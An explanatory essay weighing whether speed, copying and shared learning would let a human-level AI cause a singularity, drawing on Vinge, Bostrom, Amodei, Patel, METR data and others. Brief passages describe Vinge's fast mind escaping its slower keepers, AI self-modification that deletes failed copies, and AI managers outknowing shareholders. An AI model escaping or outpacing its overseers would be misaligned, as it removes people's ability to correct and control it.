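# What speed, copying and shared learning would add to a human-level AI

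## What "human-level" leaves open

Human-level AI is AI that can do any mental task about as well as a capable person given the same thinking time. No such system exists yet, though the best models have reached that standard on some kinds of work. Some people use the phrase to mean a system that could hold any office job, and others mean one that could pass for a person in conversation. The definition above is narrower because it concerns only what a system can produce in an hour of thought.

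An AI that does in an hour exactly what a person does in an hour meets this definition. The definition doesn't specify how many hours' worth of such work the AI does in a day, how many copies of it exist, or how it acquires its knowledge. A person thinks at a roughly fixed pace, can't be copied, and needs about twenty years of upbringing and schooling before starting a profession. A program of equal ability could run faster on faster chips. Its owner could start a thousand copies, each with everything the original had learned, and might find a way to pool what the copies later learned separately.

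Writers on AI disagree about how much speed, copying and shared learning would add. Some think these advantages matter more than matching human ability and would by themselves bring a "singularity", even if no machine ever had a better idea than a clever person could. Others expect a large acceleration, comparable to earlier waves of new technology. They disagree partly about facts, such as how fast and cheaply the copies could run, and partly about what "singularity" means.

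### Weights, training and copies

Most AI systems today are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long chain of simple arithmetic, mainly multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and their values store what it has learned.

Training sets those values, starting from random weights. The developer's software gives the network a passage of text without its next word, compares the network's prediction with the real word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. In later rounds, called reinforcement learning, the software rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that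 a program can confirm as correct.

Inference is the use of a trained network: chips compute an output from a user's input without changing the network's weights. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so a long train of reasoning takes many passes through the network in a row. Each running instance of the model is a copy. Many copies can use the same weights at once because inference only reads them. For the same reason, a copy that only runs inference learns nothing lasting from its work, though it can keep notes and reread them.

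A model's weights are a digital file, so they can be copied exactly. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer in about 13 minutes. The receiving machine can then run the same network with the same skills. A person's knowledge lies largely in the strengths of roughly a hundred trillion connections between nerve cells. No instrument can read all those strengths from a living brain or write them into another, and they would not fit another brain because no two are wired the same way. People instead pass on knowledge by talking, writing and demonstrating, and each pupil has to learn it afresh.

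### Counting the work

Cognitive labour means total mental work, whoever or whatever does it. It is the product of four factors:

cognitive labour = copies × speed × hours worked × ability

Speed is relative to a person's, so a copy with a speed of 10 does ten hours of human thinking in one hour of clock time. Ability is the output of one hour of thinking, relative to a capable person's. A human-level AI has an ability of 1 by definition, but the other three factors can take any value.

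A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. A machine that never stops works all 8,760 hours in a year, so at human speed it does the work of about 4.4 people. At ten times human speed, it does the work of about 44. A thousand such copies do the work of about 44,000 people, the staff of a very large company, without any of them thinking better than a person.

Different combinations of copies and speed can produce the same total amount of work. Ten thousand copies at human speed do about 44,000 worker-years of work a year, and so does a single copy at ten thousand times human speed. But they differ on a problem that would take one person a working year and in which every step depends on the result of the last. The single fast copy finishes in 12 minutes. The ten thousand slower copies need 2,000 hours, or 83 days without a break, which is as long as one of them would take alone, because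 no copy can begin a step until the step before it is finished. The rate at which one copy works through such a chain of steps is its serial speed.

The figure of 44,000 therefore depends on work that can be divided freely. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because they could be handed out to a thousand workers. It counts debugging a complex system as a long task, because each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Extra copies would help a great deal with the maths problems and much less with the debugging.

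The figure also assumes that the copies do not repeat each other's work. A thousand copies of one model have the same weights and so the same habits and blind spots, and if all of them receive the same question, many will return the same idea. The figure further assumes that only thinking is in short supply. Copies cannot use their extra hours while they wait for an experiment, a delivery, a signature or a turn on scarce chips. Less obviously, the calculation holds the ability factor at 1 all year. People usually get better at a new job over their first year, while a model with fixed weights improves only through whatever its notes can supply.

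### Senses of "singularity"

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design a better one still. The result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion. His argument starts from a machine that is already better than its makers at designing machines. A human-level AI would not be, but many fast copies of it working on AI research might produce a successor that is.

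The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave "singularity" its currency in an essay of 1993, in which he also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that only runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that thinks better in kind. Five years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that the word covered at least three separate claims:

- Verticality: at some point technological progress becomes so fast that its curve is, for practical purposes, vertical.
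- Superintelligence: someone creates an artificial mind well beyond the human level.
- Unpredictability: there is a date beyond which nobody can foresee anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

To Bostrom, Vinge seemed to believe all three claims. If the first two came true and the third did not, people could disagree about whether a singularity had happened. Bostrom thought this question was only about the meaning of the word, but worth clearing up so that people would not talk past one another.

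Bostrom doubted the third claim, unpredictability, which holds that knowledge of the later world is impossible to get. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good outcome. He thought some predictions were quite safe, for instance that a superintelligence would spread into space at a good fraction of the speed of light, and he expected its creators' values to shape much of what followed.

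Speed and copying bear most directly on verticality. Millions of fast copies might make decades of progress in a year even if none of them were cleverer than a person. It is less clear whether they would count as a superintelligence. Bostrom was willing to apply the term, in a weak sense, to scanned human brains running at an accelerated rate. If molecular manufacturing arrived without superintelligence, he expected progress that was very fast by the standards of the day but no singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments would be an enormous job and would probably take years. Design is cognitive labour, so on this view the supply of such labour determines whether rapid progress becomes a singularity.

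Economists ask whether the economy's growth rate would rise sharply, which is easier to measure. World output has grown by roughly 3 percent a year in recent decades, doubling about every 23 years. At 30 percent a year, it would double in less than three years. An economy could also become much richer once, as a stock of new workers came into use, and then continue growing at its old rate. That one-time gain would be very large, but it would not be a singularity in the economists' sense. In the stricter mathematical sense, growth is singular only if output would pass every finite level before a fixed date.

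Two people can therefore agree about what will happen, including a thirtyfold speed-up of research, and still disagree about whether it counts as a singularity.

### How far the premise holds in late 2026

In November 2026 the best models met the human standard on a good deal of software work but fell short of it on much other work. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

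METR estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear criteria that a program can check. To measure their length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the model on each task six times, then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.

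*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives METR's latest results. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

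A horizon of 27 hours measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long the model works or how fast it thinks. A model that solved a 27-hour task in twenty minutes would have the same horizon as one that needed a week. METR does not publish exact running times, which vary greatly with the company that hosts the model and the software around it, but it reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Part of that lead comes from producing code at a faster rate, but much of it comes from taking fewer actions. The agents often write code in one go that a person would write by trial and revision, and they have less to look up. In terms of the four factors, some of their apparent speed therefore counts as ability.

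Outside checks support the trend better than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

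Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR also had them design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In a second test, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The difference probably comes from training. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was right.

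Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan to run a thousand copies and let them choose the best result.

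Figures from inside the AI companies are similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks unaided. The rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

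The writer Ramez Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data prove the benchmark horizons misleading. He calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a project. A specialist might work up to ten times faster, so a task that METR rates at an hour could take an experienced researcher as little as six minutes. After Naam adjusts for this, a three- or fourfold gap remains. Messier work probably accounts for much of the rest, since METR's follow-up studies found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result and not just whether it passes automatic tests.

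The ability factor therefore varies by task in late 2026. It is 1 or above for many checkable software tasks and well below 1 for much research, and copying does not make up the shortfall in any simple way. METR tested an agent using OpenAI's older model GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More copies of GPT-5 would finish the first group sooner, and would help with the mixed group if someone could recognise a successful attempt. They would add little or nothing on the tasks that the agent failed every time.

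## The case that being digital matters more than being smart

If that shortfall disappeared, a model could do every mental task as well as a capable person. Writers who put most weight on speed, copying and shared learning think those advantages would change more than the gain in ability would.

In *What about the Singularity?* (2006), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers imagined that his laboratory finished a human-level program at noon on a Friday and left it running while everyone went off to celebrate. If the program thought a million times as fast as a person, it would have had the equivalent of more than 8,200 years to think by noon on Monday. Kuipers did not worry much, because he thought the program would most likely have gone mad from boredom. But if it had found ways to educate itself, he could see no limit to what it might have accomplished, even though it started out no cleverer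 than the people who built it.

### What a program can do that a brain cannot

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) catalogues the advantages of being digital, both for AIs and for uploads, which are simulations of particular human brains. It groups the advantages into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and freedom from certain human handicaps.

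The hardware advantages start from the fact that an owner can move a program to a better computer, while nobody can do much to upgrade a brain. Even a small lead in speed accumulates. Over a year, a mind that runs 10 percent faster than its rival gains more than a month of thinking time, and Sotala expected it to outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. More processors do not always make a program faster, however. He cited Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering:

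speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the share of the work that processors can do in parallel, and n is the number of processors. If 95 percent of a train of thought can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it only about 20 times as fast, because the other 5 percent must still run step by step. Sotala thought the spare capacity might instead work like a larger working memory, letting the mind consider more in each decision.

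Under self-improvement, he wrote that a mind with access to its own code could replace an old algorithm with a better one, or test changes at length on thousands of copies of itself and delete the failures. Better algorithms can matter more than better machines. On one benchmark problem in production planning, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, and hardware accounted for a factor of only about 1,000. An upload could also save its state when rested and motivated, and return to it whenever it tired.

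The first co-operative advantage is copying. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years when Sotala wrote, while a copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. Copies could also share one goal. The economist Mancur Olson showed that large groups of self-interested people struggle to provide anything that benefits all of them, because each gains by leaving the effort to others. Minds without self-interest would not have this problem. To the extent that skills come in separable modules, one mind could also master a skill and copy it to the others.

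The handicaps are mostly biases in human reasoning, such as overconfidence, which a program might lack or edit out. Removing them would make the program a better thinker, as would most of the self-improvement on Sotala's list. These changes raise the ability factor above 1, so they apply to AI that surpasses people. Only the hardware and co-operative advantages leave ability unchanged. Sotala noted that hardware advantages need hardware to keep improving, copying needs enough machines, and nearly everything else needs minds that are easy to modify. He called the extent to which digital minds could realise these advantages an open question.

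Bostrom gave a similar list of ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. The most ambitious is memory sharing, in which a billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases periodically, so that every copy knew whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. Bostrom added that this would need a standard format for memories, and that it would work between only some machine minds and not among the first uploads.

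### Fast, numerous or clever

In the same book, Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. A human-level AI could therefore be a speed superintelligence or part of a collective one, but not a quality one.

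Bostrom thought that the forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do right away. A collective is good at work that divides into parts, and a quality superintelligence could do things that people in practice cannot do at all. But he thought their indirect reach was the same, because any of them could in time create the others. Much of the case that being digital matters more than being smart rests on this claim. If enough fast copies of an ordinary researcher could design a qualitatively better mind, then whoever has the copies will eventually have the better mind too. But the claim includes no timescale, and if the work took the copies a century, it would not be an intelligence explosion.

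Speed would give a human-level AI a more flexible advantage than copying, because extra copies cannot speed up work in which each step depends on the one before. According to *Superintelligence 5*, even when work can be divided, a group has to spend effort on communication that a single mind with the same total speed does not. Groups gain from members with different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

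Bostrom gives very large figures for the possible gain in speed. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can fit no more than about a hundred sequential steps into anything it does in under a second. A modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times the top firing rate of a nerve cell. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, while optical signals between processors can travel at the speed of light. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes an example from Bostrom's book in which a simulated brain running ten thousand times as fast as a real one could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. However, these ratios compare components, and a chip may need an enormous number of cycles to do what a brain does in one step, so they show how much room for improvement there may be, not how fast a working AI would think.

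### The argument from clock speed

Loosemore and Goertzel, both AI researchers, argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) that speed alone could be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Their argument starts with an AI that understands its own design and can compete with the best human minds. A machine that could only do household chores would not cause an explosion, because human thinking would still set the pace of research. In their account, the explosion begins when a sufficiently qualified AI starts work at an AI laboratory.

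They used H for the human level of general intelligence and took an explosion to mean a rise from 1H to between 100H and 1,000H. They meant that an AI at that level would produce new knowledge and inventions 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people now do.

An AI could surpass human-level intelligence by thinking better or by thinking faster. Loosemore and Goertzel considered better thinking the harder route and thought it might have limits that nobody yet understood, whereas engineers had been making hardware faster for decades. They therefore fell back on speed to answer the objection that an AI's software might be too complicated for it to improve, replying that the AI could develop faster hardware instead.

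Another objection was that delays inside the machine would soon cancel the gain. They answered that the brain's signals are so slow that a machine of similar design could run much faster before reaching the limits set by bandwidth or the speed of light. They called a thousandfold gain from replacing nerve signals with silicon and copper a conservative estimate. No such gain would be possible only if the brain were both at its biochemical limits and close to the limit set by the speed of light, which they thought an implausible coincidence. This is a good reason to believe that physics permits a much faster mind, but it leaves open how soon anyone could build one and what an hour of its thinking would cost.

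Their best-known example is an AI scientist at 1,000H that goes from high-school physics to the invention of relativity in a single day, assuming the whole factor of 1,000 is speed of thought. A day at that speed contains 24,000 hours of thinking. Einstein estimated that special relativity took him seven years or more, according to Norton, in *Einstein for Everyone*. He also traced the theory's beginnings to when he was 16, some ten years before he published it, as University Times' *Science 2005* (2005) reports. If he worked 2,000 hours a year, the theory took between 14,000 and 20,000 hours, which would take the machine 14 to 20 hours. At 100 times human speed, it would take six to eight days. If we count calendar time instead, to allow for ideas that formed while Einstein slept or did something else, the thousandfold machine needs between two and a half and four days.

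The arithmetic therefore holds to within a small factor, but it assumes a machine with Einstein's ability. Many able physicists worked on the same puzzles around 1900 without finding the theory, and a faster version of one of them might have spent all 24,000 hours on a dead end. Loosemore and Goertzel allowed for this by requiring an AI on a par with the best human minds, which is a higher standard than matching a capable person.

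They also wrote that an AI at 1,000H might bring the next thousand years of science and technology in one year, if physical experiments did not hold it back. That would take many copies of the AI as well as speed. One machine running nonstop at 1,000 times human speed would do about 4,400 worker-years of thinking in a year. The world has roughly nine million full-time researchers, so the machine would add about 0.05% to their work, although it would be far ahead of them on any problem that a single mind has to work through. Multiplying the world's research effort by a thousand would take about two million such machines.

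The 2012 book edition of Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* includes a reply by Peter Bishop, a professional futurist. He objected that people might build an AI without understanding how it worked, as with neural networks, and that the AI need not understand itself either. That description fits today's models well. His objection applies more to an AI that redesigns its own mind than to one that only gets faster, since a faster chip can run a network that nobody understands. Bishop also complained that Loosemore and Goertzel never defined how quickly the rise had to happen. They had written that even a century-long climb to 1,000H would be an explosion "of sorts", but many people who use the word would disagree.

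### Firms made of copies

Copying was already central to Loosemore and Goertzel's argument. They pointed out that an AI that became a world expert in some field could be copied into a whole community of experts as soon as there were machines to run the copies. They expected a slower start if the first AI of this kind needed a supercomputer, because the world could perhaps build hundreds of supercomputers in a couple of years, but not a million.

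In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen if every worker and manager in a company were an AI. He thought that even people who expect human-level AI soon mistakenly picture a very smart assistant for everyone and overlook collective advantages that "have nothing to do with raw IQ".

A company like Google could then have a million software engineers, all of them copies of its best ones, with their judgement and unwritten knowledge intact. Because it would pay for training once and use the result in thousands of copies, it could afford much deeper training than any person gets, such as a doctorate in every relevant field. It could also copy a small team that had worked unusually well together and assign a thousand copies of it to different projects.

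Patel expected copying to change management even more than ordinary work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee some 200,000 employees himself. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and conduct every negotiation, so that the whole company followed one plan. Patel thought this would end the principal–agent problem among staff, in which employees pursue aims other than their employer's. He expected a worse version of the problem between the AI managers, who would know everything about the business, and the shareholders, who would know no more than they do now. A company run this way would also repeat any misjudgement in every department, and the staff who might have objected would be copies of the manager who made it.

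A central model would send out specialised copies, then merge their new knowledge through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. Patel compared this with human culture, which also accumulates knowledge across many minds, but much more slowly.

Patel expected the most expensive role in such a company to be the one whose decisions matter most. He suggested it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computation for the central model to work out the company's strategy, for instance by simulating the next three years of a market under a thousand different plans. He wrote that the money would buy millions of subjective hours of planning, among other things. If ten million hours used up the whole budget, each would cost $10,000. At $10 an hour, the same sum would buy ten billion hours, the yearly working time of five million people. His case for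 spending so much therefore depends heavily on the price of inference and on whether more thought about one company is still useful after billions of hours.

Firms themselves could also be copied. Patel took up the essayist Gwern Branwen's question of why excellent corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer was that they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. A firm made of software could reproduce its staff, culture and working methods exactly, and the market could then select among the variants as natural selection does among organisms. Firms would probably become much larger because internal communication would be so easy. But Patel did not think that one firm would necessarily absorb the whole economy. Profits and losses test a firm's plans against reality, and a firm that grew too large could lose touch with that reality.

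Patel gave himself only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right about how such firms would work. That estimate assumes human-level AI, so his doubt was about what copying and merging would then do. He later expressed some of this doubt in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he expected diminishing returns to learning on the job. The first thousand copies to work as consultants would learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He also thought AI might need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

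### A country of copies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave this view its best-known phrase, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats his 2024 definition of "powerful AI". Under that definition, the computers used to train the model could later run millions of copies of it, which could work on separate tasks or together. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except when waiting for the physical world or other software. Amodei asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that 50 million people have appeared somewhere in the world, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten mental actions in the time anyone else takes one.

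Amodei's geniuses are well above human level, so isolating what speed and copying would add means assuming human-level ability instead. A million copies working without a break at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking as about 44 million full-time workers. If all of them did research, they would supply about five times the labour of today's nine million researchers. At 100 times human speed, they would supply nearly fifty times the labour of today's researchers. Reaching the lower of Loosemore and Goertzel's thresholds, a hundredfold increase, would take about two million copies at 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, or about 20 million at 10 times, the bottom, even if no effort were wasted. "Millions of copies" can therefore mean a fivefold increase in research labour or one large enough to meet their definition of an explosion.

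In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay that introduced the definition, Amodei rejected the idea of a sudden singularity, in which such a system would transform the world within seconds or days, because it would still have to build hardware and wait for biological experiments. He did expect large gains where clever people are scarce. In biology, he thought important new tools and techniques, which now arrive about once a year, could come ten times as often or more. For the economy as a whole, he has suggested that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible, which would double output every four to seven years instead of every 23. China sustained growth near the lower end of that range for about three decades, but the world as a whole never has. Even at 20 percent a year, output would take almost four decades to grow a thousandfold.

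### The argument in steps

These writers differ in emphasis, but their reasoning fits a common argument:

1. An AI can do any mental task about as well as a capable person, hour for hour. (Starting assumption)
2. Everything it has learned is in its weights, which its owner can copy exactly. (Fact about software)
3. Many copies can use the same weights at once, and none of them needs rest. (Fact about software)
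4. Each copy can think many times faster than a person at a price that its work repays. (Empirical bet)
5. Chips and electricity are cheap and plentiful enough to run millions of copies. (Empirical bet)
6. The work of the copies adds up, so that a million of them get far more done than a thousand. (Empirical bet)
7. What one copy learns from its work can pass to the others, without each having to learn it afresh. (Empirical bet)
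8. Laboratories, factories, customers and governments can absorb the output about as fast as it comes. (Empirical bet)
9. Therefore research and production would speed up enormously, perhaps a hundredfold or more, even if no AI thought better than a person.

The two facts about software are true of today's neural networks, and they are why the view is so persuasive at first. By themselves, they show only that an owner can run as many copies as the available machines can hold.

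The case bets on both affordable speed and cheap copies, but either could partly make up for the lack of the other. If fast thinking proved expensive, many copies at human speed could still transform any work that divides into parts, though they would not speed up a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. If chips were scarce, a few very fast copies could still do remarkable things in mathematics. Amodei expects many copies because a developer who has just trained a model already owns a great deal of hardware to run it on. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has used the same reasoning to estimate how many copies there would be.

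Without shared learning, the copies would still supply a great deal of labour, but each would have to learn its employer's business from scratch, and none would benefit lastingly from what the others found out until the developer trained a new model. Some writers base almost their entire argument on shared learning. An essay in Time magazine held that a computer that reached human intelligence would "necessarily soar past it", and cited machines' ability to share knowledge easily as a key advantage. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has made the same point about copies that share weights. Patel was more guarded in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026. He acknowledged that combining many separately updated sets of weights into one model may be harder than updating the weights for a single user, although he expected researchers to solve that too.

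Each bet could partly succeed, so moderate disappointments could combine into a large one. If someone expected a hundredfold gain, but all five bets turned out only half as well as hoped and the shortfalls multiplied, the gain would be about threefold. But the bets are not independent, since cheaper chips would help with both speed and the number of copies, and fast copies might find better ways to share what they learn.

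The writers who make this case disagree about how much real-world obstacles would slow progress. Loosemore and Goertzel expected a larger supply of scientists to find ways around slow experiments. Amodei also thinks that intelligence will find ways around many such obstacles over time, but he expects them to hold back even a country of geniuses at first.

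## The case for a surge and not a singularity

Vernor Vinge did not think that a human-like mind would bring a singularity just by running fast. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's essay from other futurists, including Bostrom. Several expected human-level AI to arrive and bring rapid improvement, but not a break in history.

### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, discussed fast thinking to ask whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds on the masters' clock. Vinge called such a mind weakly superhuman, but he had little doubt that it would escape within a few years of its own time.

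Strong superhumanity would take more than faster thinking. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. He expected readers to answer no, because extra time would not supply what a dog's mind lacks. He thought many speculations about superintelligence covered only the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow a singularity.

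Vinge reserved the word "singularity" for minds better in kind because he meant a point at which our existing models of the world fail. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Vinge expected superhuman minds to bring another change of that size. Without them, he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In his replies to the 1998 comments, he reduced his idea to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress and that progress under it would be harder to understand than any before. He treated a near-vertical rise as just a plausible side effect, and nothing had to become infinite. By this definition, human-like minds could speed up research a thousandfold without causing a singularity.

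Copying and shared learning are harder than speed to classify as weak superhumanity. Vinge described minds that exchange thoughts at very high bandwidth, and selves whose pieces can be copied and merged, to convey how strange strong superhumanity would be. An AI that began at human level might therefore become strongly superhuman by merging its copies, even if extra speed could never make it so.

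The usual reply to the dog example is that people, unlike dogs, accumulate knowledge. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall made this case in *Self-improving AI* (2007). He agreed that chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, because there is a ceiling on the concepts they can form, and he allowed that a single person might have a ceiling too. But he saw no upper limit on what the scientific community can learn. It replaces its basic concepts when they fail, and it has come to accept ideas that run against human instinct, such as a planet spinning through space. Anyone who can build a human-level machine can also build a community of them. Hall concluded that such machines might be faster and hold more than people do, but would differ from us only in quantity.

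Hanson similarly argued that a goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot grasp anything abstract, whereas people can reason about minds quite unlike their own. Groups of people also manage systems that no single member understands. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this, but he still felt intuitively that there could be minds we could not comprehend.

If Hall and Hanson are right, a thousand years of fast human-like thought would produce many new ideas. This strengthens the case for speed, but it also removes one reason to call the result a singularity, since people could in principle understand whatever the machines discovered.

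Hall suggested that the average person might not quite be capable of open-ended learning, and put the IQ needed for research at about 140. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might therefore just get a lot of work done, while one at 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. He also worried that a single mind, however fast, could become set in its ways, since science often depends on mavericks who defy their field. A thousand copies with the same habits of thought might have the same problem. Hall therefore did not expect runaway improvement until there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, which would make any takeoff slower.

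Recent progress has undercut one of his reasons for calm. He predicted that the first human-level AIs would do the work of secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but today's models come closest to the human standard in software.

### Waiting for everyone else

The philosopher Max More, another of the 1998 commentators, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He was sure that human-level AI would arrive, and he thought weak superhumanity would probably follow easily once engineers sped that AI up. But he doubted that much better minds would come soon afterwards, or that they would transform the world within days or weeks.

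More pointed out that a superfast human-level thinker would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower minds to co-operate. It would also still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. He expected a few such thinkers to make little difference to the world. Millions of them, working together on science, technology and organisation, would bring "impressively swift improvements" but no radical break.

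He also did not expect them to design a better mind quickly. Human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, and they have not produced anything higher. One AI might think much faster than one person, but a community of people can also do a lot of thinking by dividing it up. Unless someone had fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, more or faster thinking would make no major difference, and enormous improvements might take years, decades or centuries.

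Human researchers' failure so far to build better minds is weak evidence about what a workforce of AI copies could do, unless the problem is one that extra workers cannot divide up. Suppose that 10,000 people work on it full time. A million copies running nonstop at 10 times human speed would do the work of about 44 million people, which means that each year they would do 4,400 years' worth of the whole field's work. Even if nine-tenths of that were wasted, 440 years' worth would remain.

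More's other objection was that, after making a discovery, even a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the help of people, companies and other machines to change the world, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before clear productivity gains began to appear, because they first had to redesign how they worked. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford put the objection in mathematical terms, writing that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. He meant that nothing works perfectly. In many equations whose solution goes to infinity, adding a term for friction keeps the solution finite.

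Vinge replied to Benford that transcendent minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on the people they left behind. Similarly, a company whose staff, suppliers and customers were all fast AIs might rarely have to wait for a slow partner. It would still have to wait for experiments and construction, and the evidence on how long those take is mixed. Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

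More's surge is close to what some enthusiasts now predict. Amodei also rejects a transformation within days, and the tenfold acceleration of biology he predicts would surely count as a swift improvement. But More gave no figure for the speed of the improvement he expected, so his surge could mean anything from a good decade for science to a century's progress in ten years.

### The same curve with earlier dates

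Some sceptics think AI would mainly bring forward discoveries that people would have made anyway. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* describes a graph of how knowledge and capabilities would grow without AI, on which adding AI would change only the dates along the bottom. If research ran ten times as fast from 2030, for example, the discoveries that people alone would have made by 2130 would arrive by 2040.

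The essay is part of a series that the institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, began in February 2009. It is unsigned, but Hall almost certainly wrote it. He became the institute's president that month, and the essay refers to its author's earlier paper on evolution and the scientific community as learning systems, a description that fits his 2007 paper.

Hall distinguishes two things that people call intelligence. One is IQ, which stays fairly stable through a person's life. The other is the growing knowledge and sophistication of science, which clearly feeds on itself, because a better instrument or method spreads and improves many scientists' work. Hall therefore expected a self-improving AI to resemble the scientific community, only faster. He wrote that anyone who disagreed would have to believe that people could write a program that no arrangement of intelligent people, however fast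 they ran, could simulate.

Hall imagined a robot whose brain consisted of 100,000 high-end human equivalents, each running 100 times as fast as a person. He was willing to call this a hyperhuman intellect, but he thought the same humans could, in principle, understand anything it could if they had enough centuries.

The line could not stay exactly the same, however, because some fields depend on thought more than others. Fast thinkers might bring a theorem forward by a century, but a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years. Mathematics would therefore get further ahead of medicine than in a purely human future. Hall himself made an exception for knowing how to build a machine with common sense, which he thought might greatly improve companies and governments and so lead to a different future.

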